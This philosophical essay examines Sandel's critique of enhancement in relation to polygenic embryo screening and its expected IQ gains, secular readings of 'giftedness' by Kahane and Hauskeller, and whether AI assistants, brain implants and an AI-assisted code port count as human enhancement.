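Julian Savulescu, whose defence of drugs in sport inspired the Enhanced Games, thinks parents should do roughly what Sandel warns against. In *Procreative Beneficence* (*Bioethics*, 2001), he argues that couples should select, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life, or at least as good a life as any of the others, based on the available information.

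Savulescu's simplest case is a couple with two embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Tests find nothing wrong with one, and a predisposition to asthma in the other. Nearly everybody would pick the first. Savulescu says the reason is that asthma tends to make a life go worse, and that this reason applies to more than diseases. If a poor memory or a gloomy temperament also makes a life go worse, couples have the same sort of reason to select against those. When he says couples should select this way, he means that they have good reason to do it. Others may try to persuade them, but the state may not force them.

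Sandel can accept the choice in the asthma case because it is made for the sake of health. A poll that Silver quoted in Washington suggests that many people reason the same way. Only 11 percent of respondents thought parents should decide which genes a child gets, and 70 percent said God should, but 75 percent would have given their own child genes for resisting disease. Sandel and Savulescu disagree about choices made for other reasons. Savulescu in effect extends transforming love back to the moment when parents choose whom to have, and accepting love begins only after that choice.

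His principle also assumes that we can tell which traits make a life go better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), disability scholars doubt this and think we are no better placed to judge than the eugenicists were. Savulescu could fairly answer that parents and schools make such judgements every day. A more practical difficulty is that the principle can require only as much of parents as the available information supports. For traits such as intelligence, that information now comes from polygenic embryo screening, which ranks IVF embryos by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.

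### How a company ranks embryos

Clinics have tested embryos for single-gene disorders for years. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which develops in people whose HBB genes contain a specific mutation. Height, intelligence and most common diseases instead depend on thousands of variants that each contribute a little.

To find those contributions, researchers run a genome-wide association study. They compare the DNA of very large numbers of people and estimate, for each variant, how much the trait tends to differ between people who carry it and people who don't. The score is then a weighted sum:

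score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is the estimated effect of one copy. Suppose there were only three variants, worth +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 IQ points. An embryo with 2, 1 and 0 copies would score 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. An embryo with 1, 0 and 2 copies would score 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and rank higher. A real score works the same way with far more variants.

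The expected IQ gain from picking the top-scoring embryo depends on how many embryos a couple has and how much their predicted IQs vary. IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, and the score explains some share of its variance, R². Embryos with the same parents also differ from each other less than strangers do. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the genetic variance between siblings at half of that in the population. The predicted IQs of one couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(R²/2). On average, the best of five embryos is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it.

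Nucleus Genomics, an American company, sells a ranking by predicted IQ. It estimates that its model explains about 19 percent of the variation, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. That gives a standard deviation of 15 × √0.095, or about 4.6 points, and a gain of 1.54 × 4.6, or about 7.1 points, for the best of ten. Nucleus's own figure is 7.2. The same sum with a weaker score, explaining 5 percent, gives much less:

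| Embryos | Expected gain over the average embryo, R² = 5% | Expected gain, R² = 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 4.4 points | 8.6 points |

Going from ten embryos to twenty adds only a point and a half, even with the better score. Nucleus also advertises a gap of 14.3 points for ten embryos, but this is the difference between the top embryo and the bottom one, which is the right comparison only for a couple who would otherwise have picked the bottom one.

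These estimates have risen quickly. Gwern, an independent writer, calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the scores available in 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points, and that the most scores of this type could give was about 9. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. They also found that in most of the large families they studied, the child with the top score for height was not the tallest.

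Individual children would vary widely around the average. If siblings' scores correlate at about a half, brothers and sisters typically differ from their family's average by roughly ten or eleven points. A genetic score that explains 19 percent of the variation leaves most of that difference to other genes, upbringing and chance. About one time in four, the child from the top-ranked embryo of ten would score below the average of the children the couple could have had.

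Machine learning produces better weights. A simple score estimates each variant's effect separately, but neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so it counts some signals more than once. Machine learning methods fit all the weights jointly and shrink those that look like noise. Nucleus's latest models, which it calls Vitruvian, use about 7 million variants for intelligence. Better weights affect the calculation only by raising the share of variance explained, and the gain grows with the square root of that share. Raising the share from 5 to 19 percent roughly doubles the gain. Larger samples also raise the share, so not all of the improvement comes from machine learning.

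The share itself is also open to doubt. Early scores picked up the advantages of growing up in a well-off family along with the effects of genes, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, so companies need to test their scores on siblings. Nucleus did so with about 40,000 siblings, but all were of European ancestry, and scores predict worst for people unlike those in the original study. Herasight, a rival firm, published a paper on its own IQ predictor but withheld the algorithm. The journal's *Editor's Note* says that outsiders therefore can't verify how much variance the score predicts, and that one reviewer strongly recommended rejection unless the company supplied the details.

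In its press release *Genomics Goes Public* (2025), Nucleus Genomics promises couples with five embryos a risk reduction of more than 50 percent for common diseases such as Alzheimer's and diabetes. This reduction is relative, so for a disease that affects one person in a hundred, halving the risk would spare five children in every thousand. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) found that couples gain far more by choosing the embryo with the lowest risk score than by only discarding one with a very high score. In the commentary *What's the use?*, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) concluded that the benefits would be few.

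### What parents could buy in 2025 and 2026

Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025 with the slogan "Have your best baby". Femtech Insider reported that in the launch video, the founder said his favourite feature let parents name their embryos and leave notes on the ones they liked. By December 2026, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026), the company said it could screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and make predictions about height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour and intelligence.

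Companies have also started to advertise IVF to people with no medical need for it, as *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) describes. In 2004, Sandel thought few couples would put up with the difficulty and expense of IVF just to choose a child's sex.

Doctors' organisations have mostly opposed the trend. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that polygenic screening lacked the evidence of safety and efficacy needed for clinical use, and that selecting for traits like intelligence lay outside reproductive medicine. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the evidence didn't show that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as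 an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, published the same month, compared picking embryos by breast-cancer score with picking them by the usual quality grade. The two chosen embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would affect a child's health.

Editing embryos would give parents more direct control than screening, because it changes an embryo's DNA instead of only picking among embryos. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, and other scientists were outraged. Editing for intelligence would be much harder than this. If thousands of variants each contribute a fraction of a point, changing one has almost no effect, and changing hundreds multiplies the risk of mistakes. D'Agostino (2026)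 writes in *Optimized Offspring*, an essay on embryo editing, that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't. Nucleus sells them a choice among unedited embryos.

### Is such weak control mastery?

Polygenic screening isn't yet mastery, if mastery means bringing nature under our will. A couple with ten embryos can choose only among ten random combinations of their own genes. They can't get a variant that neither of them carries, and their bet on an embryo fails about a quarter of the time, whereas the sperm-sorting clinic usually delivered the trait parents asked for. Kurtulmuş points out that even perfect control over genes would leave a child's environment to chance.

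But Sandel defines the drive to mastery as a wish, which people can have without the means to fulfil it. Someone who slips a worthless love potion into another person's drink has still tried to control that person. On this definition, people can show the attitude as clearly by using a clumsy technology as by using a precise one. Elective IVF is better evidence of the attitude than the slogans, which marketing staff wrote. A woman who takes weeks of hormone injections and has her eggs retrieved under sedation for an expected gain of around five IQ points must want that control quite badly, or feel great pressure to want it. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening firms create such pressure by pushing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. This extends what Sandel calls hyperparenting to the time before pregnancy.

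Couples who need IVF anyway are in a different position. They have several embryos and somebody must choose one, usually an embryologist who grades them by appearance. It is hard to see much hubris in using a score to choose between embryos with equal grades, particularly a score for heart disease. The wish for control may be enough to bring the first group within Sandel's criticism, but the criticism seems to apply only slightly to the second. Given his reply to Kamm, Sandel also can't assume that everyone who looks at a score has the same motive.

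Weak control could also be worse than strong control in one respect. Parents who pay for a ranking get a prediction to measure the child against, and it will often be wrong. Under perfect control they would at least get the traits they chose. Wrong predictions might teach parents the openness to the unbidden that Sandel values, or might equally lead them to blame the child or the clinic. Researchers could find out by following families who chose by score and families who went through IVF without one, and asking the parents what they expect and how they handle disappointment. So far the evidence about screening comes from the "modeling rather than clinical outcomes" in *Foretelling the Future*, and it concerns the children's traits, not their parents' attitudes.

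### What Sandel's view implies for the law

Sandel has not called for a ban on enhancement, and his argument would be an awkward basis for one because it is about attitudes. Dionne pressed him on this in Washington, asking him to suppose that tall people turned out to be somewhat healthier and that a father who secretly wanted a basketball player gave health as his reason. Sandel replied that judging whether a stated reason is the real one is a familiar problem, which also comes up when legislators pass laws that happen to benefit a religion. Embryo screening makes the problem worse because one report can cover diabetes, body mass index and eye colour, and no official can tell which result decided the parents' choice.

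When the bioethicist Cynthia Cohen asked Sandel which rules he wanted, he said he had no worked-out list. His suggestions, recorded in a Pew Research Center transcript, mostly avoid inquiring into anyone's motives. He had no objection to choosing a child's sex to avoid a sex-linked disease. If choosing a child's sex as a consumer preference became common, he would probably want to discourage it, though he didn't know how. He thought it might be reasonable to let sperm banks operate but forbid them from advertising the eugenic features of what they sold. For elective cosmetic surgery, which he called a small vice, he suggested a "sin tax" to fund reconstructive surgery for people who couldn't afford it, though he wasn't sure he favoured the idea.

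The advertising rule fits the present market best, and it goes further than the National Advertising Division's recommendations. The Division objects to claims that the evidence doesn't support, so a company with a more accurate score could satisfy it. Sandel's rule would also apply to accurate claims. Savulescu would presumably oppose the rule, since he wants parents to have the information and act on it. Neither of them wants the state to choose for parents, but they would disagree about what it may do to influence the choice.

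## Whether talents can be gifts without a giver

Sandel calls talents and children gifts, but a gift ordinarily comes from somebody. This raises the questions of who gave them and whether his argument can persuade people who think nobody did. In the *Atlantic* essay, Sandel describes the sense of giftedness as "in part a religious sensibility", but adds that its resonance "reaches beyond religion". His book defends this by pointing out that people call an athlete or a musician gifted without assuming anything about God. In a passage that Meilaender quotes, Sandel explains that they mean only that the talent isn't wholly the person's own doing, "whether he has nature, fortune, or God to thank for it". Commonweal notes that even strident secularists talk this way.

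People often call talents gifts without believing in a giver, but this is weak evidence that the idea makes sense without one. People also say that the sun rises without believing that it moves around the earth. Sandel needs "gift" to mean more than "unearned" because he wants the idea to restrain what we do.

At the 2004 event in Washington, the philosopher Bill Galston asked Sandel, "Can something be a gift if there's no giver?" Lee Silver thought the answer was no, and asked whom we were supposed to feel indebted to. According to the Pew Research Center transcript, Sandel called it an open question and said he wasn't sure of the answer. He named God, nature and chance as the leading candidates for the source of our gifts, and said each might lead to a different account of how to honour them. He also doubted that religion always favours restraint, since the Puritans strongly emphasised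 a human vocation to transform the world.

Readers of the book disagreed about how well Sandel's argument works without God. Harry Brighouse thought Sandel had at least found reasons that "pass secular muster". Another reviewer, in Metamagician3000's *Sandel against perfection* (2007), agreed that nobody earns their genetic potential but denied that this makes it a gift "we'd be ungrateful to reject".

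### Chance and the unbidden

The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane makes the most careful attack on Sandel's appeal to chance. In *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011), he accepts that people without religion can and should ask what attitude to take towards the world, so he doesn't dismiss Sandel's argument as disguised religion. But he thinks Sandel has misunderstood both mastery and the unbidden.

Kahane calls something unbidden if it is outside our control. It needn't be random or surprising, since the sun rises unbidden every morning. He points out that an event outside one person's control may be another person's choice. When a speaker cancels a talk, the cancellation is unbidden relative to the organisers, even though the speaker chose it. It would be absolutely unbidden only if no agent had brought it about.

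If God exists and is ultimately responsible for everything that happens, nothing is absolutely unbidden. Kahane's example is the Moravian Church, which once drew lots to settle important decisions, including whether a couple should marry. The Moravians believed the lots expressed God's will, so they weren't open to pure chance. Kahane concludes that only an atheist can be fully open to the unbidden, which is nearly the opposite of what Sandel's critics usually say.

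Atheists have less reason than believers to leave things alone. Believers can trust that events serve a good plan, even one they can't understand, whereas atheists would be leaving the outcome to something with no purposes. If atheists could have made the outcome better, their restraint suggests that they don't much care about it. Kahane therefore thinks that atheists should start with a presumption in favour of mastery.

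The distinction is a good one, but it weakens William F. May's phrase less than Kahane suggests. "Openness to the unbidden" only requires that parents didn't choose their child's traits. Whether somebody else did makes no difference to what the parents have to learn, so believers and atheists can both learn it, though they have different reasons for wanting to. People often decline control over things that matter to them. They toss a coin to be fair, they refuse to be told how a novel ends, and some expectant parents ask the doctor not to reveal the baby's sex. In each case, though, they get something out of not choosing, and a secular defender of Sandel has to say what chance is useful for.

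Kahane also thinks Sandel confuses mastery with willfulness. He thinks Sandel's warning that we will have nothing left to affirm outside our own will fits someone like Milton's Satan, who knowingly rejects goodness because he will accept no limit. Mastery is different because we can master only what resists us, and anyone trying to produce a good result is bound by standards of goodness she didn't invent. Parents who select an embryo for the child's welfare are serving something outside their own wills. If they wanted to impose an arbitrary will, Kahane says, they would pick traits at random, which is what the genetic lottery already does.

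This seems right about parents who care whether the child's life goes well. It is less clear what standard the sperm bank's customers were trying to meet when they asked for dimples. Kahane expects some parents to be shallow, but he blames their values and says we should try to change those directly, without forbidding the technology. Sandel could accept most of this, since he criticises tennis camps too. He would add that a market that invites parents to browse for traits will also shape their values.

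Kahane argues that nobody really wants more of the unbidden, and he describes ways we could get it. We could choose spouses by lottery. We could make contraception compulsory but give it random flaws, so that pregnancy could happen at any time without warning. We could replace the genetic lottery with a fully random one, in which parents had no idea whether a child would be black or white, tall or short. No one thinks family life is disfigured because we don't do these things.

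The marriage lottery example does not count against Sandel, who says that we do choose spouses for their qualities and that parenthood is valuable partly because it is different. He never argued that chance should play as large a role as possible. The example of shuffled genes is harder for him to answer. If having unpredictable children teaches parents humility, having completely unpredictable children should teach them more. Sandel would have to say that the present mixture of resemblance and surprise is about right, and he could defend this only by describing what families gain from it.

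Kahane also doubts that parents learn openness mainly from their child's genes. If parenthood were the main way to learn it, people without children, including monks and nuns, would have a poor grasp of reality. He suggests that parents learn more from the child's developing will than from the colour of her eyes. Children whose parents choose their genes still develop a will of their own, so a girl selected for musical talent can refuse to practise.

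Kahane's last argument is that protecting chance is itself a kind of control. A government that banned embryo selection to preserve the unbidden would be deciding how much chance there should be, and only complete passivity would avoid this. He adds that opponents of enhancement may be the ones with an unpleasant drive for mastery, since they want to control technology and keep the future familiar. The first point is clever but weak. Someone who leaves her phone at home so that nobody can interrupt her walk is controlling one thing in order to be open to others, and that isn't paradoxical. Sandel objects to the one-sided triumph of control, so he can consistently use some control to resist it. The second point is a guess about motives, and Kahane offers no more evidence for it than Sandel does for the hubris of parents.

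### Healing, stem cells and the order of nature

Nature, like chance, doesn't settle what we should leave alone, because it produces diseases as well as talents. Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics and shares Sandel's suspicion of enhancement, objected that the giftedness of nature "also includes smallpox and malaria, cancer and Alzheimer's disease". He said that knowing that something is given isn't enough to decide whether to accept it, train it or fight it. John Harris, a British philosopher who supports enhancement and rarely agrees with Kass, makes the same objection.

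In the essay, Sandel replies that medicine "does not desecrate nature but honors it", because it allows a child's natural capacities to flourish. This assumes that nature favours the child over the malaria parasite, though the reply sounds right for a broken leg. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. In *Human nature and respect for the evolutionarily given*, Powell argues that facts about evolution and development raise problems for critiques of enhancement that presuppose a given biological potential. Old age is an awkward case for Sandel because forgetfulness is natural in the old, so a drug that reversed it would honour nature by undoing a natural change.

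Sandel gave a better answer when Galston and E. J. Dionne questioned him in Washington. He said the distinction between therapy and enhancement can't settle cases by itself, and that we have to ask what good an intervention serves. He was inclined to accept a genetic change that worked like a vaccination, because its purpose would be health. Galston mentioned the Council's view that enhancing soldiers might be more acceptable than enhancing athletes, and Sandel said he would worry about it in the same way if the change wasn't for the soldiers' health. On this account, we decide what to do by looking at human goods. Giftedness still matters, because Sandel thinks a life bent on mastery is impoverished, but it no longer determines which parts of nature we should keep.

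Sandel's views on embryo research make this answer harder to defend. In the book's epilogue, he calls the genetic engineering of designer babies the ultimate expression of hubris, then praises stem cell research on unimplanted blastocysts, which are embryos a few days old, as "a noble exercise of our human ingenuity". Yuval Levin, reviewing the book in The New York Sun, complains of "contortions of logic". Sandel accuses opponents of embryo research of inconsistency, since if they believed what they said they would picket IVF clinics and hold funerals for embryos. Levin thinks Sandel's own position is inconsistent.

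Sandel's opposition to designing children doesn't strictly contradict his support for embryo research. He objects to the designers' attitude, whether or not an embryo is a person, and he has always accepted research that aims at cures. His remarks about animals are harder to reconcile with embryo research. In the Council paper, he suggested that any unease about hens engineered to be content in their cages must come from a sense that an animal's life is also a gift and that our control over it should have limits. If that is a reason to limit what we do to hens, it is fair to ask why it isn't also a reason not to destroy human embryos for their cells.

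Sandel could answer that the research serves healing, while the altered hen serves egg production. This is defensible, but it means a good enough purpose overrides the respect owed to a gift, and supporters of enhancement believe their purposes are good too. The language of gifts doesn't settle Sandel's disagreement with Levin either. Levin agrees with much of what Sandel says about the gifted character of life, but thinks the epilogue implicitly rejects human equality.

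Sandel's argument would be stronger if nature had purposes of its own, because those purposes could guide how we treat what we are given. He seems to have been drawn to this view. The last sentence of the Council paper calls the alternative to shaking off our unease "the re-enchantment of nature", which would mean learning to see nature as a meaningful order again. He left that sentence out of the *Atlantic* essay.

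Kahane points out that Sandel himself refers to the "discovery" that nature was not a meaningful order, and people can only discover what is true. If nature has no such order, re-enchanting it would mean pretending, which Kahane says would itself disfigure our relation to reality. Sandel may have meant "discovery" only loosely, as what people took themselves to have found out. But Kahane has another objection that doesn't depend on that word. If there were a natural order that told us how to live, we could simply follow it, and we wouldn't need to talk about mastery or the unbidden at all.

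In his review of Sandel's book, *A better life, or just hubris?* (Times Higher Education, 2007), John Shand argues that Sandel wrongly assumes that things other than persons either have value in themselves or are there to be used. Shand says people can also value things for their own sake. Somebody can value a tree as a tree, without thinking of logs for the fire and without supposing that the tree would have value if no one existed to value it. Shand means this as a criticism, but it would let Sandel keep his reverence for the given without any metaphysics. On this view, however, a person who sees the tree only as logs isn't making a mistake about the tree.

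The same problem affects "hubris" and the Greek myth Sandel uses to illustrate it. He calls the ambition to remake human nature Promethean, but *Prometheus and the Drive to Mastery*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, objects that he has the myth wrong. Prometheus gave people writing, medicine and mathematics, but he also took away their knowledge of the future, which seems inconsistent with wanting them to master nature. When he stole fire, he was returning something Zeus had withheld from them, and Zeus punished him for defiance. The post also argues that Sandel gives too little evidence that anybody has the Promethean drive. One reader commented that most educated Westerners get the gist, and that myths usually stop making sense if you look at them too closely.

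Sandel's argument doesn't depend on mythology, but Prometheus offended a god, and without the god it is hard to say whom he wronged. Kahane makes the same point about enhancement. If there is no cosmic hierarchy, no one can overstep their place in it. Shand offers a kind of hubris that atheists can recognise. People who set out to improve human nature presume to know what a good life is, and he doubts that anyone is sure enough of this. His worry about getting things wrong is serious, but it isn't Sandel's. Sandel thinks something would be lost even if parents got exactly the child they wanted and she was happy.

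### Gratitude with nobody to thank

Michael Hauskeller, a philosopher then at the University of Exeter, has made the fullest attempt to defend the idea of giftedness, in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life* (2011). He admits that Sandel's reasoning "doesn't sound like a conclusive argument at all", but he thinks that Kass and Harris have confused what is gifted with what is merely given.

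Anything can be given, he says, but not everything given is a gift. A gift has to be good for the recipient, or at least be meant to be, so a load of rubbish isn't a gift even if it arrives on your birthday. Nobody can demand or earn a gift, and it might just as easily never have come. Unlike a loan, it belongs to the recipient, but it isn't simply property, because someone who throws a present away has misunderstood what it was. On this account, a healthy body can be a gift, but a disease normally can't.

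This answers Kass's list of diseases, but the philosopher John Danaher warns that Hauskeller risks begging the question by making goodness part of the definition of a gift. Danaher favours enhancement, with some conditions, but wanted to hear the best case against it. He examined Hauskeller's paper in a series of blog posts that began with Philosophical Disquisitions' *Can the Giftedness Argument be Salvaged?* (2013). Hauskeller also allows that a disease can be a gift if it benefits the person who has it, and mentions Michael J. Fox, who describes his Parkinson's disease this way. Danaher worries that people can talk themselves into seeing almost any misfortune as a gift, which would again blur the line between the gifted and the given.

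Hauskeller's account also has a simpler problem. Kass asked which of the things nature gives us we should keep, and Hauskeller's answer amounts to "the good ones". A boy who is five feet five and hates it can reply that his height was given to him but isn't a gift. Even if something is a gift, it doesn't follow that we shouldn't improve it. Someone who inherits a good violin can have a better bridge fitted without disrespecting anyone.

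Hauskeller replies that the habit of improvement spoils our appreciation of what we have. He quotes Voltaire's line that the better is the enemy of the good, and applies it to the transhumanist Nick Bostrom, who imagines posthumans enjoying music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak". If Mozart is good only until something better turns up, so is the posthuman music, and there is no reason to expect it to satisfy anyone. This is a good argument against people who are never satisfied. But most people who want something better don't despise what they already have, and a listener who discovers Bach after Mozart usually goes on enjoying both.

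The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objects that "gifts require a giver but nature offers no likely suspects to occupy this role." Hauskeller responds by discussing gratitude instead of gifts. People are grateful for their health, for being able to see and walk, and for having healthy children, often without having anyone in mind to thank. He draws on the philosopher Robert Solomon, for whom it is enough to recognise that we are beneficiaries of good fortune in a cruel universe. Hauskeller goes further and says that this kind of gratitude is the basic one, because he thinks we couldn't be grateful to another person unless we could already see that a good thing had come to us undeserved. He doubts that there could be a community whose members were truly grateful to each other but never for being alive.

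Danaher agrees that gratitude needn't be directed at a person, and adds that a divine giver creates difficulties of its own, because that giver would also be responsible for diseases. Kahane disagrees, arguing that it is a kind of idolatry to take pure chance for a real gift and feel indebted for it, because an indifferent universe is not a benefactor. Shand points out that people usually call it foolish and superstitious to curse bad luck, and asks why revering good luck should be any wiser.

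The disagreement is mostly about two meanings of "gratitude". One is a feeling of being glad about something you know you didn't earn, and Hauskeller is surely right that atheists have it. The other is a debt, which has to be owed to someone, and the debt was supposed to stop us treating our genes however we like. Hauskeller partly addresses this by noting that people often pass on what they received. For example, parents get back less than they give, but their children give to the next generation, and blood donors help strangers. But feeling moved to give blood doesn't oblige anyone not to select an embryo.

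Danaher defines hyperagency more strictly than Sandel does, as a state in which virtually every aspect of a person's life, including her nature and desires, is open to choice. Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement would ever produce this state, because he thinks even extreme enhancements would leave plenty outside our control. Hauskeller replies that what matters is whether people's *sense* of giftedness suffers, however much they actually control.

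In his second post, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher notes that this reply defends the argument against Buchanan but turns it into an empirical claim about what people come to believe. He hadn't seen any studies of it. He also wonders whether we romanticise exchanges made out of gratitude, since he would pay blood donors if that saved more lives. And even if enhancement did erode gratitude, other feelings might move people to help each other.

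### What survives without God

Hauskeller finally presents Sandel's argument as a claim about wisdom. Where Kamm asks whether a drive to mastery could make enhancement wrong, Hauskeller says Sandel is asking whether enhancement is good for us, and whether people who lose the sense of giftedness lose part of a good life. Sandel's own remarks in Washington fit this reading well, and it is the version that survives without theism. An atheist can believe that people live better when they notice how much of what they have is luck, and that parents get more out of their children when they aren't checking them against a specification. Tim Lewens reaches a similar but narrower conclusion in *Enhancement and human nature* (2009). He thinks Sandel has identified an important worry about the use of some enhancements by some parents, but that his arguments tell against "procrustean parenting" and not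 against enhancement in general. (Procrustes was the robber in Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit his bed.)

The secular version of Sandel's argument lacks the authority a giver would provide. If God gave us our talents, people who remake them to suit themselves may be wronging him, even if they flourish. Without God, they wrong nobody, and a critic can say at most that they are missing something. They may answer that they aren't, or that a child with a better memory is worth the loss, and Sandel then has to weigh one good against another. He also can't object to all enhancement, because his criticism wouldn't apply to a couple who chose an embryo by its genetic score and then loved the child with no less wonder.

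## Whether the argument reaches AI tools and brain implants

Sandel wrote about drugs and genetic engineering, which change the body in a way that an AI assistant does not. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a case has the same memory and reasoning ability afterwards, so it isn't obvious that she has enhanced herself.

### Enhancing a person or using a tool

In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind. A DeepMind employee sat at the board and placed the stones where the program recommended. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2023) asks whether the employee had in effect become able to beat the world champion.

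Most people would say he hadn't, but Nyholm sets out several ways of seeing it. One comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a person's mind can extend into the things she uses. Their best-known example is a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook, always carries it and trusts what he finds there. They think the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. If they are right, somebody who relies on an AI system in the same way has a better mind than she used to. Nyholm also suggests that a person and an AI system may form a group, and that the group is what has improved. Or AI may let people behave as if they had enhanced themselves, which he describes as giving them a kind of artificial intelligence.

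The DeepMind employee fits the last description best. He resembles the man in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces good answers in Chinese by following rules for arranging symbols. A person who pastes a chatbot's essay into an email is in nearly the same position, but the notebook comparison better suits someone who argues with the chatbot for an hour and then rewrites the essay.

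In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish enhancement from other help by asking whether a technology alters the user's own functioning. A calculator gives the right answer to a long multiplication by sparing the user the mathematical reasoning, and she is no better at mathematics afterwards. They call such help intellectual augmentation (the IA of their title), a broad category that also includes true enhancements. They suspect that AI advisers in the near term will augment their users without enhancing them.

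Their test works better than asking what a person can still do once the technology is gone. Ritalin wears off by the evening, but it enhances a healthy student because she does the studying herself while it lasts.

Nyholm also considers whether credit could settle the question, but it seems the wrong test. He and several coauthors have argued that typing a prompt shows neither talent nor special effort, so the user may deserve no credit for the output. Even so, AI could enhance her, just as growth hormone enhances a healthy boy who deserves no credit for his extra height.

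An ordinary AI assistant isn't an enhancement by Erler and Müller's test, but Sandel might still object to it. He found the drive to mastery in tennis camps and cheeseburgers, and since he objects to an attitude, calling the assistant "only a tool" doesn't fully answer him. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came close to displaying that attitude on a 2025 earnings call, when he said that without his contact lenses he would be at a "cognitive disadvantage", and that people without AI glasses would probably be at one too, compared with their colleagues and competitors. In *Offloading Ourselves*, Brian Boyd (2026) asks whether taking off the AI glasses would really be like taking out the lenses. In Sandel's terms it wouldn't be, because lenses have done their job once they restore normal sight, whereas AI glasses give an advantage that lasts only until a competitor buys a better pair.

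### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records brain activity through implanted electrodes or scalp sensors, and AI algorithms decode the signals. Erler and Müller cite studies in which paralysed people used such devices to control tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs by thought.

An implant like this gives a paralysed woman back the ability to act. She still supplies the effort, since she has to decide what to do and concentrate on doing it, and the limit the implant overrides is an injury. Erler and Müller call these devices "therapeutic enhancements" because healthy people can't move a cursor by thought. They put COVID-19 vaccines in the same class because the vaccines give people an immunity that humans don't normally have. Sandel should have no trouble with either, since both serve health.

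A decoder can also weaken the woman's agency while restoring her speech. If it guesses the rest of her sentences, as a phone keyboard does, and guesses so well that she stops finishing them herself, it becomes harder to say whose words they are. Sandel's main objection doesn't apply here, because the decoder's purpose is still therapy rather than enhancement.

An implant that supplied an ability would be different. A healthy accountant might, for example, have a chip that sends her the answer to any sum, so that it comes to her like a memory. The device is imaginary, like Sandel's batter with implanted chips, but it shows where Sandel disagrees with Erler and Müller. The chip does what a calculator does, and on Clark and Chalmers's view it makes no difference whether the calculator is inside her head or outside it. Sandel could say that it does make a difference, because he cares what she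 was willing to do to get the ability. Implanted electrodes can cause scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage. As with elective IVF, someone who accepts those risks for an edge at work must want the edge very much or feel great pressure to have it.

The pressure may come from AI itself. Erler and Müller describe Elon Musk's argument that progress in AI will make humans obsolete unless they augment themselves by merging with it. According to Boyd, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written enthusiastically about "the merge" and co-founded Merge Labs to bring it about. In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, Fekete (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with more reluctance. If machine intelligence opens up possibilities that people can't understand or take part in, altering our brains may be the only way to benefit from it and still decide what it is for.

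Sandel argued in 2007 that people disempower themselves when they re-engineer themselves to fit the world. His argument applies almost unchanged to brain implants meant to help people keep up with AI. Companies chose to build the machines that people would be competing with, and the heads of some of those companies are also offering the implant surgery. Fekete answers that people who can't follow what the machines are doing can't change the world either. That is a fair answer, but it assumes there is no other way to keep up, such as building the machines more slowly.

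Devices that aren't implanted raise a smaller version of the same worry. BrainCo designed a headband that reports students' attention levels to their teachers, and its trial in some Chinese schools caused controversy. The headband serves the same demand for performance that Sandel blamed for the use of Ritalin, though it doesn't alter the brain.

### One engineer and 535,000 lines of code

Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript code. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, published *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, an account of moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines of code. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

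A programmer who translated 500 finished lines a day, a fast pace, would need 1,070 days, nearly three years without a day off. The supervisor can't have followed the work line by line either, because just reading the old code in eleven twelve-hour days would mean reading more than a line a second.

The engineer need not have changed much, and could probably translate no more code by hand after the port than before it. Claude did the translating, while the engineer gave instructions and checked the results. The port was therefore no longer limited by how much work one person can do in a day.

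This could be read as the erosion of agency, the objection that Sandel ranked second. The more the engineer relies on Claude, the more admiration should pass to Claude or to the people who trained it. However, the engineer could stop the work, reject it or change the instructions, which the batter with the chips could not do. The Zig version had also settled most of what the new program had to do. If we admire the engineer for judging that the port was worth doing and that the result was good enough to use, the engineer keeps that credit.

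Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, offers a way to tell when delegation has gone too far. Yao thinks people can stop doing a routine calculation without losing any agency that matters, but they do lose it when nobody can explain, challenge or repair the delegated work, even though it looks as good as ever. On that view, it matters less that the engineer didn't write the Rust code than whether someone at Bun understands it well enough to explain why it works as it does. After 11 days that is uncertain, though a team that keeps maintaining the code will learn a lot about it.

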